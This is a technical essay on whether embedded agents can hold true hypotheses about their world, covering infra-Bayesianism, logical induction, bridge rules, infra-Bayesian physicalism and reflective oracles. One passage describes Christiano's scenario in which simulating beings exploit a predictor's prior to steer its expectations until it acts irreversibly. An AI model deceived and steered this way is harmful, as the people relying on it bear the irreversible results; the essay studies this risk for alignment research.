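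Here $K(\text{future})$ is the description length of the agent's next stretch of inputs and outputs, and $K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$ is the description length when the program also gets the agent's past as input. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because both terms are small. An agent that acts on coin flips also scores close to zero, because both terms are large and nearly equal. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past. The highest score an agent can reach has upper and lower bounds that depend on its capacity.

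Nobody can compute $K$ in general, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. The agent observes only its own actions, and a predictor tries to learn to predict the next one. The score is the error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus the error of a copy that keeps learning. To score well, the agent has to act in ways that the frozen copy predicts badly but the learning copy can learn to predict.

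Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network for choosing the actions. Deep linear networks, in which each layer only takes weighted sums, kept a high score by producing slowly changing waves. Adding layers raised the score a lot, and widening them raised it a little. In deep ReLU networks, which also replace negative values with zero, the score collapsed and the actions had no predictable structure. These experiments contain no outside world, so they test whether a network can keep learning, not whether it can model its surroundings. The paper also proves that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning, but this result comes partly from the choice of score, which is zero whenever the predictor stops changing.

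### Hypotheses about part of the world

Kosoy instead assumes only that the universe has some simple, easily computed properties that an agent can exploit, rather than that the whole universe is simple and easy to compute. To use this weaker assumption, an agent needs hypotheses that describe those properties and leave everything else unspecified.

In infra-Bayesianism, the theory Kosoy developed with Appel, the basic kind of hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any weighted average of two members is also a member, and "closed" means that the set includes the limits of its members. For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

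Kosoy's standard example is a world that consists of an endless sequence of bits, every second one of which is zero. The hypothesis is the set

$$C = \{P : P(x_2 = x_4 = x_6 = \dots = 0) = 1\}.$$

In one member of $C$, all the other bits are ones, and in another they are fair coin flips. In a third, they record which computer programs eventually halt, which no program can compute. An agent can write down $C$ in a few symbols and check it by looking at every second bit, even if the world as a whole is uncomputable.

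In the interview, Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't average all the distributions in the set. Kosoy answered that the average is itself a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the bits that the hypothesis was meant to leave open. If the agent can compute those predictions, it is again assuming that these bits take little computation to predict.

A set of distributions gives a range of expected utilities for each course of action, so the agent needs a rule for choosing among them. Infra-Bayesian agents judge each policy $\pi$ by its worst case within the set and choose the policy whose worst case is best:

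$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in C}\ \mathbb{E}_P[U(\pi)],$$

where $U(\pi)$ is the utility that the agent gets from following $\pi$. Kosoy and Appel give the name "Murphy" to whatever picks the worst case.

Suppose the agent may bet a dollar at even odds on any bit. Betting on zero for every second bit wins a dollar each time under every distribution in $C$. Suppose 60% of the other bits so far have been ones. A Bayesian might expect this to continue and bet on one, for an expected gain of 20 cents. An agent whose only hypothesis is $C$ declines, since $C$ includes distributions on which the next such bit is certainly zero. If the 60% rate does continue, the agent forgoes an average of 20 cents per bet by declining.

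The caution applies only within a hypothesis, which is a single credal set. Infra-Bayesian agents also have a prior over credal sets, and they use it to average the worst cases. Let $D$ be the subset of $C$ in which each of the other bits is a one with probability at least 55%, whatever came before. In the worst case, betting on one has an expected gain of 10 cents under $D$ and an expected loss of a dollar under $C$. If the agent gives $D$ a probability of 95% and $C$ the remaining 5%, the bet is worth 4.5 cents and the agent takes it.

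A reader of the 2020 post asked whether a gambler who plans for the worst case would think only about a meteor that might come through the ceiling. The reply was that if the gambler gives 5% probability to "anything could happen", that hypothesis has the same worst case for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. The reader objected that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, keep their value even if the meteor comes. The reply was that the gambler might then call their parents, since little would be lost by calling if there were no meteor, but would otherwise go on playing.

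Credal sets alone are too simple for agents that revise their beliefs. In an example from the post, an agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails" without knowing which of two rules sets its reward. Under one rule, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under the other, it gets 0.5 for either answer if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the flip, the best plan is to always say "tails", which guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. An agent that says "heads" when it sees heads can guarantee only 0.25. But once the coin has landed heads, each answer earns 1 under one rule and 0 under the other, so an agent that considers only what can still happen no longer has a reason to follow its plan. Kosoy and Appel fix this by adding to each hypothesis the utility that the agent would have expected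 if the coin had landed the other way.

Infra-Bayesianism doesn't remove every computational obstacle for an embedded agent. A reviewer who called the infra-Bayesianism post their favourite 2020 work on the foundations of agency noted that the theory still relies on physical impossibilities, such as operating over all possible infra-Bayesian hypotheses and searching everything that could happen for the worst case.

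## Whether an agent can learn a law it cannot run

Kosoy's argument depends on the premise that an agent can learn from a hypothesis only if it can compute what the hypothesis predicts. Vinayak Pathak, who has written papers on learning theory, questioned this premise in the comments under Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), an introduction to infra-Bayesianism. Gelb had written that an agent cannot "specify a hypothesis that has greater computational complexity than itself". Pathak agreed that a learner cannot simulate a process more complex than itself, but he didn't see when learning would require an exact simulation.

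### Two functions that are easier to tell apart than to compute

In Pathak's example, a learner has to identify an unknown function that assigns a whole number to every graph. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. There are two candidate functions. One gives the size of the graph's largest clique, a group of points with a line between every two of them. The other gives the size of its largest independent set, a group of points with no lines between them. Both numbers are NP-hard to compute, which means that a fast general method for either would also give fast methods for many other search problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

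A learner that may choose the graph needs only one question to tell whether the function measures cliques or independent sets. It asks about a graph of 1,000 points with a line between every two. The answer is 1,000 if the function measures cliques and 1 if it measures independent sets.

One sentence can specify either function, so Gelb's wording is too strong. Pathak concludes that the difficulty of learning must depend on how complex the whole hypothesis class is, not on how much computation each hypothesis takes. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) credits Blumer and three colleagues with proving this for the amount of data a learner needs in yes-or-no classification. The number of examples needed depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible combination. But that result ignores computing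 time, and the obvious way to learn from so few examples is to try every hypothesis in the class.

Pathak's learner can choose an input on which both functions are easy to compute. Suppose it instead received a graph of 100,000 points, with a coin flip deciding whether to connect each pair. No known method computes either function on such a graph in a reasonable time, so the label would be of little use. Even after identifying the function, the learner couldn't predict the label, so it would know which law holds without knowing most of the law's consequences.

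### Kosoy's three conditions

Kosoy replied that Pathak's point was true but "mostly immaterial". Outside contrived examples, she wrote, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. She found it extremely implausible that any class could meet three conditions at once:

- people can specify it in practice;
- learning it is feasible;
- it contains an exact description of the real universe.

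She uses "in practice" to mean that the designers can build the learner without already knowing nearly everything about the universe and writing that knowledge into it. They need a learner because there is so much they don't know, so the class has to be very broad.

Any two of these conditions are easy to meet together. A class that contains only the true universe requires no learning, but nobody knows enough to specify it. The class of all programs is easy to specify and includes the universe if the universe is computable, but no agent can learn it in general. A class of coin biases is easy to specify and learn, but it doesn't include the universe. Kosoy judges it plausible that the three conditions conflict, but doesn't prove it.

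The demand for a practical specification may be the easiest to satisfy. Physicists didn't need to be omniscient to search among short equations of a few familiar kinds. Such a search produced the laws behind everyday life, which Carroll fitted on a slide. An exact description of an agent's observations also needs starting conditions and a bridge rule, but a hypothesis can assign probabilities to the starting conditions instead of listing them. It is harder to tell whether an agent can feasibly learn such a class when nobody can run its true member.

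### How physicists learn laws

Like Pathak's learner, physicists choose systems for which they can solve the equations. A student can solve Schrödinger's equation exactly with pen and paper for a hydrogen atom, which has one proton and one electron. The solution gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, which experimenters can measure. In the same theory, describing the joint state of 300 particles with two possible states each takes up to $2^{300}$ numbers. That is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, roughly the number of bits that Lloyd counts in all the matter of the universe. Nobody has solved the equation exactly for a cup of water, but physicists believe, with good reason, that it holds there too.

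An agent can also confirm a law by computing its predictions after the observations arrive. Suppose the laboratory's computer, which has been scrambling a published number for a year, displays the last digit of its current result once a day. An agent that starts from the published number today, on equally fast hardware, will compute each digit a year after it appears. If a hundred digits in a row match, the agent can be almost certain of the rule, since the probability of guessing them all is $10^{-100}$. Kosoy's premise is therefore too strong if it requires an agent to compute a prediction before the observation arrives.

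Even so, tests on solvable cases can't distinguish every pair of candidate laws. Pathak's method works because the two candidates give different answers on some input, and the learner can compute both answers. But a rival to Schrödinger's equation could be identical to it except when more than a million particles interact, and every test on a small system would fit both. Physicists reject such a rival because it is more complicated, and a Solomonoff prior gives it less weight for the same reason. If the exception takes 40 extra bits to describe, the prior odds against it are about a trillion to one. That is a sensible bet, but the experiments on hydrogen don't change the odds. A class as broad as the one Kosoy has in mind contains an enormous number of such rivals.

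A confirmed law also yields no prediction where the agent cannot compute its consequences. Aronowitz and Lombrozo, in *Learning through Simulation*, discuss someone who imagines tilting a glass to work out the angle at which the water would spill. They argue that this is a form of learning in its own right, distinct from both inference and observation. A person can know perfectly well how water behaves and still have something to learn about the glass. The agent in the laboratory example is in this position every day. It knows the rule and the starting number, and it can do no better than give each possible digit for tomorrow a 10% chance. (Where physicists can't solve the basic equations, they often have a solvable description at a higher level, such as the theory of fluids.)

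In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, adamShimi (2021) concludes that a setting is still non-realizable if the agent knows the true hypothesis but lacks the resources to compute it. This might look like a choice of definition, since the agent could include the law in its list of hypotheses and assign it a weight.

The arithmetic supports adamShimi. The guarantees for realizable worlds depend on the inequality $Q(x) \ge w\,P(x)$, where $P$ is the true distribution, $w$ is the weight the learner gives it, and $Q$ is the learner's overall probability distribution. The true rule gives probability one to the digits that actually appear. The agent gives each of them 1/10, so after $k$ digits $Q$ has fallen to $10^{-k}$. If the agent assigns the rule a weight of $2^{-100}$, the inequality fails at the 31st digit. The agent's total surprise grows by about 3.3 bits a day without limit, while the regret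 bound would have capped it at 100 bits. Assigning a weight to the rule therefore doesn't secure the bound unless the agent can also compute the rule's probabilities.

### A short, fast hypothesis that nobody can find

A hypothesis can be easy to run but infeasible to learn, as with the pseudorandom generator that stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. Suppose an agent has the generator's program and observes the output, but doesn't know the seed. Its hypothesis class has one member for each seed, or about $1.2 \times 10^{77}$ members, and the agent can run any one of them in a fraction of a second.

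Very little data is enough to determine the seed. Each output bit eliminates about half of the wrong seeds, so after 276 bits the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about one in a million. But searching for the seed takes too much computation. A machine that had tried $10^{18}$ seeds every second since the big bang would have tried about $4 \times 10^{35}$, or four in every $10^{42}$ possible seeds. An ideal Bayesian that begins with equal weights on the seeds has at most 256 bits of surprise over the whole output, while an agent that can't find the seed and gives each bit even odds has a million bits.

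The computation needed to find a hypothesis is therefore a third constraint, besides the hypothesis's length and running time, and more data doesn't remove it. *Computational Sample Complexity* (Decatur, Goldreich and Ron, 1997) recalls that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some classes can be learned with unlimited time but not in polynomial time, however many examples the learner has. The class of seeds is easy to specify and contains the exact truth about the sequence, so it fails only Kosoy's condition that learning be feasible.

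A bounded learner can still model data sensibly when it cannot find the law behind them. *Machine Learning and Complexity* (Fortnow, 2026) treats machine learning as producing probability distributions that a computer can evaluate quickly. Its main result is that any such distribution that models pseudorandom output at least as well as fair coin flips do is essentially the distribution of fair coin flips. The best efficient model is therefore false, because it treats pseudorandom output as truly random.

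The difficulty of finding the seed does not rest on the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that many hardness results used to assume. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives. The conjecture was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in $n$. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

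$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The new algorithm's running time is less than exponential but still grows faster than any polynomial. The one-way functions that pseudorandom generators depend on only have to resist polynomial-time algorithms, so the new algorithm is too slow to rule them out. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and they would not exist if P equalled NP, but *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026) lists P versus NP among the unsolved problems.

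The refutation does rule out some stronger assumptions. An attacker can turn the search for a seed into a 3-SAT problem with roughly one variable for each elementary operation of the generator. If the number of operations grows only in proportion to the seed's length, the new algorithm finds the seed in less than exponential time. It doesn't help against the 256-bit seed, because for a generator that performs 100,000 operations, the exponent in the algorithm's running-time formula is about 100,000, leaving aside an unspecified constant factor, compared with 256 for trying every seed.

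An agent may still predict well even if it cannot find the true hypothesis. Pathak's *Computational Complexity of Binary Classification* gives an example that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro found. Someone secretly assigns true or false to each of, say, 1,000 variables. The learner sees 3-SAT clauses, each labeled by whether the secret assignment satisfies it. The hypotheses are the $2^{1000}$ possible assignments, each short and quick to evaluate. But a fast method that always found an assignment fitting the labels would solve 3-SAT, and so would give every problem in NP a fast randomized algorithm.

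A learner that only needs to predict labels can store each clause it sees in a table, along with its label. There are 8 billion possible clauses, and after about 37 billion examples drawn uniformly at random, the table covers 99% of them. The learner can then predict well without using the true hypothesis, even though that hypothesis is in its class. This works only because the clauses repeat, but an agent in the physical world rarely meets exactly the same situation twice.

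### Probabilities for consequences that nobody has computed

The agent that waits for tomorrow's digit is uncertain about mathematics, since the rule and the starting number already determine the digit. Uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows is called logical uncertainty. An ideal Bayesian has none, but a defender of simple laws could propose a less demanding standard, in which the agent takes the law as an axiom and assigns probabilities to consequences it has not computed.

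Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors worked out a way to do this in their 2016 paper *Logical Induction*. Imagine a market in mathematical sentences, where a share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true. The price of the share is the sentence's probability, so a price of 10 cents means 10%. The traders are all the betting strategies that a polynomial-time program can carry out. A slow theorem prover settles sentences one by one. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. An algorithm that sets the prices is called a logical inductor if none of these traders can exploit the market.

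They also proved that logical inductors exist, by constructing one. Each day it does roughly the following:

1. It runs a growing number of traders from the list and collects their orders, which may depend on the prices but must vary smoothly with them.
2. It scales the orders down so that no trader can lose more than a fixed budget.
3. It adds them together into one combined order, in which each trader has a fixed share.
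4. It searches for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Such prices always exist. If the combined order is to buy a share even at a dollar, the price can be a dollar, and the buyer cannot profit. If it is to sell even at zero, the price can be zero. Otherwise, purchases and sales balance at some price in between. The traders' total gain and their losses are therefore both limited, so no single trader can grow rich without limit.

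This guarantee is useful to an agent with a law it can't run. Suppose the digits in the laboratory look random to every efficient strategy, and one in ten is a 7. If the market kept selling shares in "7" at 8 cents, a trader could buy one every day and gain 2 cents on average, so the price has to approach 10 cents. If the rule produced only even digits, a trader could keep betting against odd ones until their price fell towards zero. A logical inductor can also give theorems high prices before their proofs can be found. If a fast program lists an endless series of theorems, the price of each theorem on the day it is listed gets closer to a dollar as the list goes on, even if the proofs are far too long to find by then.

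Logical induction doesn't require a true hypothesis in the class, because its traders aren't hypotheses about the whole of mathematics. The trader that bets on even digits may have no strategy for anything else, but it still forces the prices to reflect the pattern it bets on. The fully correct distribution would give every theorem probability one, and no program can compute it. adamShimi explains that logical induction counts as a non-realizable approach because its guarantee that nobody can exploit the prices does not depend on the true distribution.

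So logical induction replaces realizability with a guarantee that no efficient strategy could have done much better in the long run. The agent's surprise at the digits still grows by 3.3 bits a day, even though the law is among its axioms. The guarantee gives no useful bound on how long the prices take to become good. The algorithm has to run the traders it guards against, so it takes more computation than any of them, and its search for prices is far too slow to be practical. The guarantee also covers only predictions, and adamShimi points out that an agent that acts needs guarantees about expected utility.

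Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* extends the approach from logic to more general forecasting. According to adamShimi, its guarantees depend only on whether the truth has some property that is efficient to compute, meaning that it belongs to a certain convex set of distributions. As with the credal sets of infra-Bayesianism, the forecaster still needs something exactly true on its list, but this can be a fact about one feature of the world, such as that the digits are always even.

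## Whether locating the agent within the world helps

Even an agent that could simulate the laws of physics could not use them alone to predict what it will see. The laws describe quantum fields and spacetime, whereas Bayes' rule requires the probability of something the agent observes, such as the next image from its camera. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a later AXRP interview, Kosoy told Filan that the laws of physics are therefore not a valid hypothesis for an agent whose evidence is its own sensory input. The agent also needs a bridge rule, which specifies where in the world it is and how the physical state there becomes its input. If the agent acts, the rule must also specify how its commands become physical movements, such as those of a robot arm.

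Someone who thinks simple laws are enough can accept all this and reply that the bridge rule is short.

### Laws plus an address

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, builds a hypothesis out of two programs. The first, $q$, generates the whole history of the universe as a string of bits, like the file of an extremely detailed film. The second, $s$, reads that string and outputs what one particular observer sees. Hutter's model observer is a video camera. A pair of programs is acceptable if it reproduces the camera's record so far, and of the acceptable pairs he chooses the one with the smallest total length,

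$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s).$$

He includes $s$ because some universes are easy to generate but useless for prediction. For example, a program of a few lines can print the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), joined into one endless string. That string contains every finite string, including a full record of our universe if that record is finite. The program would be an excellent theory of everything if only $q$ counted, but predicting anything with it requires knowing where in the string our universe is, and that address is about as long as the record itself. Schmidhuber's program that runs all programs has a milder form of the same defect. An address within its output has to include the program for our universe, so the total is slightly longer than for ordinary physics.

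Hutter finds that locating a person within one ordinary universe takes few bits. He numbers the stars in order of formation and estimates very roughly that $3 \times 10^{22}$ have existed, so the Sun's number takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and one person among seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program simulating gravity and the Standard Model would fill about ten pages, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest such program might be a tenth as long. In either case, specifying the person's location adds less than 1% to the program's length.

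An address among $N$ places takes $\log_2 N$ bits, which grows very slowly with $N$. Suppose there were one candidate place for each of the $10^{120}$ operations that Lloyd allows the universe since the big bang. The address would take

$$\log_2 10^{120} = 120 \times \log_2 10 \approx 399 \text{ bits}.$$

An extra 399 bits raises Solomonoff's bound on a learner's total squared error by about 138, which is very little over a billion observations.

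Quantum randomness need not add to the description either. For a theory that gives only probabilities, Hutter adds a third term to the total, $|\log_2 P(o)|$, where $P(o)$ is the probability the theory gives to the observations. He notes that this term is huge for modern physics, but any rival that cannot predict the outcomes has this term too. Solomonoff's bound omits the term because the bound compares the learner with the true probabilities, which don't predict the outcomes either. A hypothesis can therefore treat the agent's own branch of the quantum world as random and use no bits to describe it.

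Chance makes an address less useful, though. If random events decide how galaxies form, star number $n$ is a different star in each possible history, and in most histories there is no agent at the address's coordinates. The agent's observations then have to rule out the histories in which that place is empty. A rule that picks out a certain kind of camera, wherever it is, avoids this problem but has to describe the camera.

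### The translation may be longer than the laws

Hutter's 111 bits cover only the observer's location. His program $s$ also has to contain the observer's powers of perception, and he gives no estimate for those. Kosoy thinks they need more bits than the location does. How a quantum field determines a pixel's value depends on how the camera is built, and in conversation with Filan she called the translation "something monstrous". She and Appel think the bridge rule is probably longer than the laws of physics.

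They give no figure, and nobody seems to have written out a bridge rule for a real camera. Parts of it would compress well. A camera's memory is a regular grid, for example, so the rule could describe one memory cell and the spacing between cells. It would still have to define, in terms of fields, which arrangements of electrons count as a 1, and keep track of a chip that moves with the Earth. That could easily take more than 399 bits. It is unclear whether it would take more than Hutter's 160,000.

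For an ideal predictor, the answer hardly matters. Suppose the bridge rule is ten times as long as Hutter's program for the laws, and the two together take 1.76 million bits. The predictor's total surprise is then at most 1.76 million bits more than if it had used the true hypothesis from the start, and a video camera can produce that much data in about a second.

Kosoy and Appel expected this reply. They answer that a longer description can slow practical learners much more than Solomonoff's bound suggests, especially when they have to act. Suppose an agent gets a reward only if it enters the right password of $n$ bits, and a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. With 20 bits, the agent needs about half a million attempts on average, and with 40 bits about half a trillion. Each extra bit of description doubles the time, whereas in Solomonoff's bound it adds at most one bit of surprise.

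A long bridge rule also gives an advantage to any rival hypothesis with a shorter one. Kosoy discussed a scenario, due to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which intelligent beings in a simpler universe simulate the agent and write its observations somewhere easy to specify, such as the spins of certain electrons. If this saves 100 bits, the Solomonoff prior favours the simulation by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The beings could then make the agent expect whatever they liked until one of the predictions failed, and by then the agent might have done something irreversible. Kosoy said that the idea seems really weird but becomes more convincing with thought. The scenario needs a universe whose laws are simple enough and whose inhabitants want to do this, and the extra bits for picking out the right simulation could cancel the saving.

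### A towel over the camera

In Kosoy's main example of what goes wrong with bridge rules, someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, and every pixel goes black. The robot has been using a hypothesis that consists of normal physics and a bridge rule. A rival hypothesis matches it as long as any pixel is lit, but under the rival, the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes once all the pixels are black.

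No physicist would take the rival seriously, since nothing about one camera could affect electromagnetism everywhere. To write such an exception into the laws themselves, a physicist would have to define this camera and its pixels in terms of fields, which could take as many bits as the bridge rule. But the robot's hypothesis already includes a bridge rule that outputs the pixels, so testing whether they are all black takes only a few more instructions.

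If the test and the change to physics take 20 bits together, the prior odds against the rival are only about a million to one. Months of observation with the lens uncovered don't change those odds, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until the first blackout. If the exception had to include a 10,000-bit definition of the camera, the odds against the rival would be about $2^{10{,}000}$ to one.

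The odds against this particular rival are a million to one, and the first towel will refute it. But many other events are just as simple from the robot's point of view, such as all the pixels turning white, and each could be paired with many absurd consequences. The robot would have to give all these possibilities a little weight whenever it considered doing something for the first time. Kosoy concludes that a prior over observations gives the observer a special place in physics. She adds that an agent with such a prior cannot make sense of theories about its own origin, such as evolution, because its hypotheses define everything in terms of its own experience.

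### What the agent would have to compute

Even if the bridge rule is as short as Hutter's address, using it takes an enormous amount of computation. In his construction, $s$ reads the history of the universe while $q$ is still writing it, and whenever $s$ needs a bit that $q$ has not yet written, the machine runs $q$ until the bit appears. The address can be so short because $q$ computes the contents of the universe. An agent that wants to score this hypothesis against its own record has to run the same computation. To find the Sun by its number, for example, it has to simulate the formation of every earlier star.

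Hutter deliberately sets this problem aside. He calls quantum electrodynamics a computational "nightmare" but says it is still the theory of all electrical, magnetic and chemical processes. He also expects his ten-page program to be very inefficient. Ignoring the problem is reasonable for someone who wants to know which theory is best, but an agent with finite hardware cannot ignore it.

In the Game of Life grid with a million cells on each side, the address of a cell takes 40 bits. A computer that stores a complete description of the grid could also store the address of the cell through which it receives its input, and it would then have an exact hypothesis about that cell. Knowing the address saves the computer some work, since it needs to simulate only the cells close enough to affect the input cell. But this region grows with every tick, and for an input cell near the middle, it covers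 the whole grid after about 500,000 ticks. Long before that, the region includes the computer itself, which can't simulate its own operation as fast as it operates unless there is a shortcut.

Treating quantum outcomes as chance makes the computation longer still. In Hutter's probabilistic version, the probability of the observations is

$$P(o) = \sum_u S(o \mid u)\,Q(u),$$

where $Q(u)$ is the probability of a history $u$, and $S(o \mid u)$ is the probability that the observer sees $o$ in that history. The sum includes every possible history, and each further yes-or-no outcome doubles their number. The agent could sample some histories at random instead of adding them all up, but hardly any of the samples would contain an observer with its exact record.

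### Searching the world for one's own program

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy also developed with Appel, doesn't use a bridge rule. Its hypotheses describe the world without adopting any observer's viewpoint, and the agent searches each of these worlds for its own program.

A hypothesis of this kind is a joint belief about the possible histories of the physical world and what programs output. The histories can be described in terms of particles, fields, or whatever else suits the hypothesis. Physical histories and program outputs are connected because, if someone runs a program on a laptop, the number on the screen depends on the program's output.

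The agent starts with open uncertainty about these outputs, using a credal set instead of one probability for each. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, explains the purpose of this with the example of 7 × 9. Suppose the physical world is consistent with the answer being 16 or 42. Then nobody has ever entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. An agent that was certain of 63 from the start could not reason this way, because it would have no alternative answers to compare.

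The comparison gives a test for whether the world is running a program. Take a program that outputs either 0 or 1. The agent works out what its hypothesis implies about the physical world if the output is 0, and then if it is 1. If the results are identical, nothing in the world depends on the program, so the agent has no reason to think that it is running. If the results share no possible history, the world is certainly running it. Otherwise, the probability that the program is running is at least one minus the overlap between the results. Suppose a lamp is on with a probability of 90% if the output is 0 and 30% if the output is 1. The two distributions share 30% for "on" and 10% for "off", an overlap of 40%, so the program is running with a probability of at least 60%.

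The agent then applies the test to its own program, which it can know in full by quining. The program takes the agent's past observations and actions as input and outputs the next action. In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It supposes first that its program would respond to a red room by lifting the left hand, and then that it would lift the right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the world is running the program with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one.

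This agent does not need an address, because any place where its program runs will do, and the number of such places doesn't matter. Kosoy doubts that copies can be counted. Two servers in different rooms seem to run two copies of a program, but it is unclear whether one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors runs one copy or two. The towel is no longer a problem either, because an exception for black pixels would have to be part of the physics, and describing it there would take a very long program.

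The theory still does not make the world realizable. In reply to a reader, Kosoy wrote that an agent that thinks of itself as part of the universe is in a non-realizable setting by definition, because it cannot have a full description of something larger than itself. But size alone does not prevent this, since a pattern in the Game of Life can store a full description of its grid. The remaining obstacle is computation. Ogren says more cautiously that, in general, an embedded agent with a single probability distribution cannot give the true state of the universe a positive probability, and that this is why the theory uses sets of distributions.

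The theory also doesn't make prediction computationally easy. To run the test, the agent has to work out what a hypothesis implies about the physical world under each possible output. When Filan asked whether anyone could compute what such an agent would do, Kosoy answered that it depends on the prior. She said the same is true of ordinary Bayesian agents, for which some priors much simpler than Solomonoff's allow fast algorithms. She expects this to hold for infra-Bayesian agents too, but had only very preliminary results.

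### Worlds that are worse than nothing

In its original form, infra-Bayesian physicalism also restricts what an agent can want. The agent can never prefer that the world run fewer programs, a restriction Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Kosoy told Filan that this is the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory.

The restriction comes from the test for running programs, which can show that a program is running but never that it isn't. A more detailed description of the world might always reveal the program somewhere. Kosoy said that, for all the agent knows, something smaller than quantum fields might encode a lot of suffering people. The agent plans for the worst case, in which the program runs whatever the agent does, so there is no point in its wanting a program not to run.

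Suppose an agent cares only about two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The principle requires the agent to rank having neither experience as the worst outcome and having both as the best. More generally, no world can be worse than the destruction of everything, and a selfish agent has to rank its own death last. A reader objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, and asked how the theory could describe people. Kosoy offered several possible answers but said she didn't know.

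Ogren's version, for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics, removes the principle. Roughly, it assumes that a program is not running unless the hypothesis gives a reason it must be. The agent can then believe that a certain program isn't running and prefer that it not run.

This has a disadvantage, which Ogren illustrates with an agent that has no idea how computations are related to physics. The original theory leaves every possibility open to this agent, but the new one turns its ignorance into a confident belief that physics and computation are unrelated. As a result, when the agent becomes more certain about the world, it may have to consider possibilities it had previously excluded.

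Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining hole. Nobody has yet defined regret for these agents in a way that makes learning possible, or proved bounds on it. In the interview, Kosoy described a simple guarantee she thought was provable. If the agent can find out which universe it is in by running an experiment, and loses almost nothing by running it, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start. This guarantee is much weaker than the theorems for realizable worlds, which don't need a decisive experiment. It also assumes the agent can trust its memory.

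### Starting from the observer

Kosoy and Appel avoid the bridge rule by removing the observer's special status. In *Law without law*, the physicist Müller (2019) avoids it by starting with the observer instead, without assuming that there is an external world.

Müller represents an observer's state as a finite string of bits, which encodes everything in its memory and current observations, conscious or not. An observer in state $x$ has some chance $P(y \mid x)$ of being in state $y$ next. His single postulate is that this chance is a version of algorithmic probability, the idea behind the Solomonoff prior. The more compressible $y$ is, given $x$, the more likely it is to come next.

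From this he derives that, in the long run, it will look to observers as if they live in an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. These laws are regularities in what the observer experiences, so they need no translation into experience. In the towel example, if an observer's future really does depend on description length, a tiny chance that everything changes when the pixels go black might be a fact about the world rather than a fault in the robot's prior.

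If Müller is right, an ideal predictor that uses algorithmic probability has the correct probabilities more or less by construction. This is close to making realizability a law of nature. But the chances in his theory are not anyone's beliefs. His example is an insect crawling over the edge of a table, which has a high chance of entering a state in which it experiences falling, even if it is too simple to hold beliefs. Unlike the insect, an agent with finite hardware can look for regularities, and it has a reason to expect them to continue. But it still cannot compute algorithmic probability, and Müller's postulate gives it no faster way to find the laws of its apparent world or to work out what they predict.

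## Whether a larger hypothesis class can contain the agent

Müller changes what a world is. Another proposal instead enlarges the agent's hypothesis class until it includes worlds that contain the agent.

AIXI's hypothesis class can't contain AIXI, because its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not. Adding an environment that contains AIXI doesn't solve this. AIXI's predictions are an average over the whole class, so a new hypothesis changes the predictions and may change the actions. The agent using the enlarged class is then different from the AIXI that the class contains.

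*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop for two players who each try to include the other's strategy in their hypothesis class. Whenever one player adds the other's strategy, its own best strategy may change and no longer be in the other's class. The players need a class that already contains the best strategies of the agents who use it.

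Small classes like this exist. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Suppose each player is sure that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, possibly forever, and then defect permanently, switching earlier if its opponent defects. The best reply, which is also in the class, is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon and then defect permanently. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the best reply.

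### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano showed how to build a very large class of this kind. They used an oracle, an imaginary device from computability theory that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. A halting oracle, for example, can determine whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, but not whether a program that consults the halting oracle will. That takes a stronger oracle, and determining whether programs that consult the stronger oracle will stop takes one that is stronger still.

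A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a program $T$, run on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than some fraction $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

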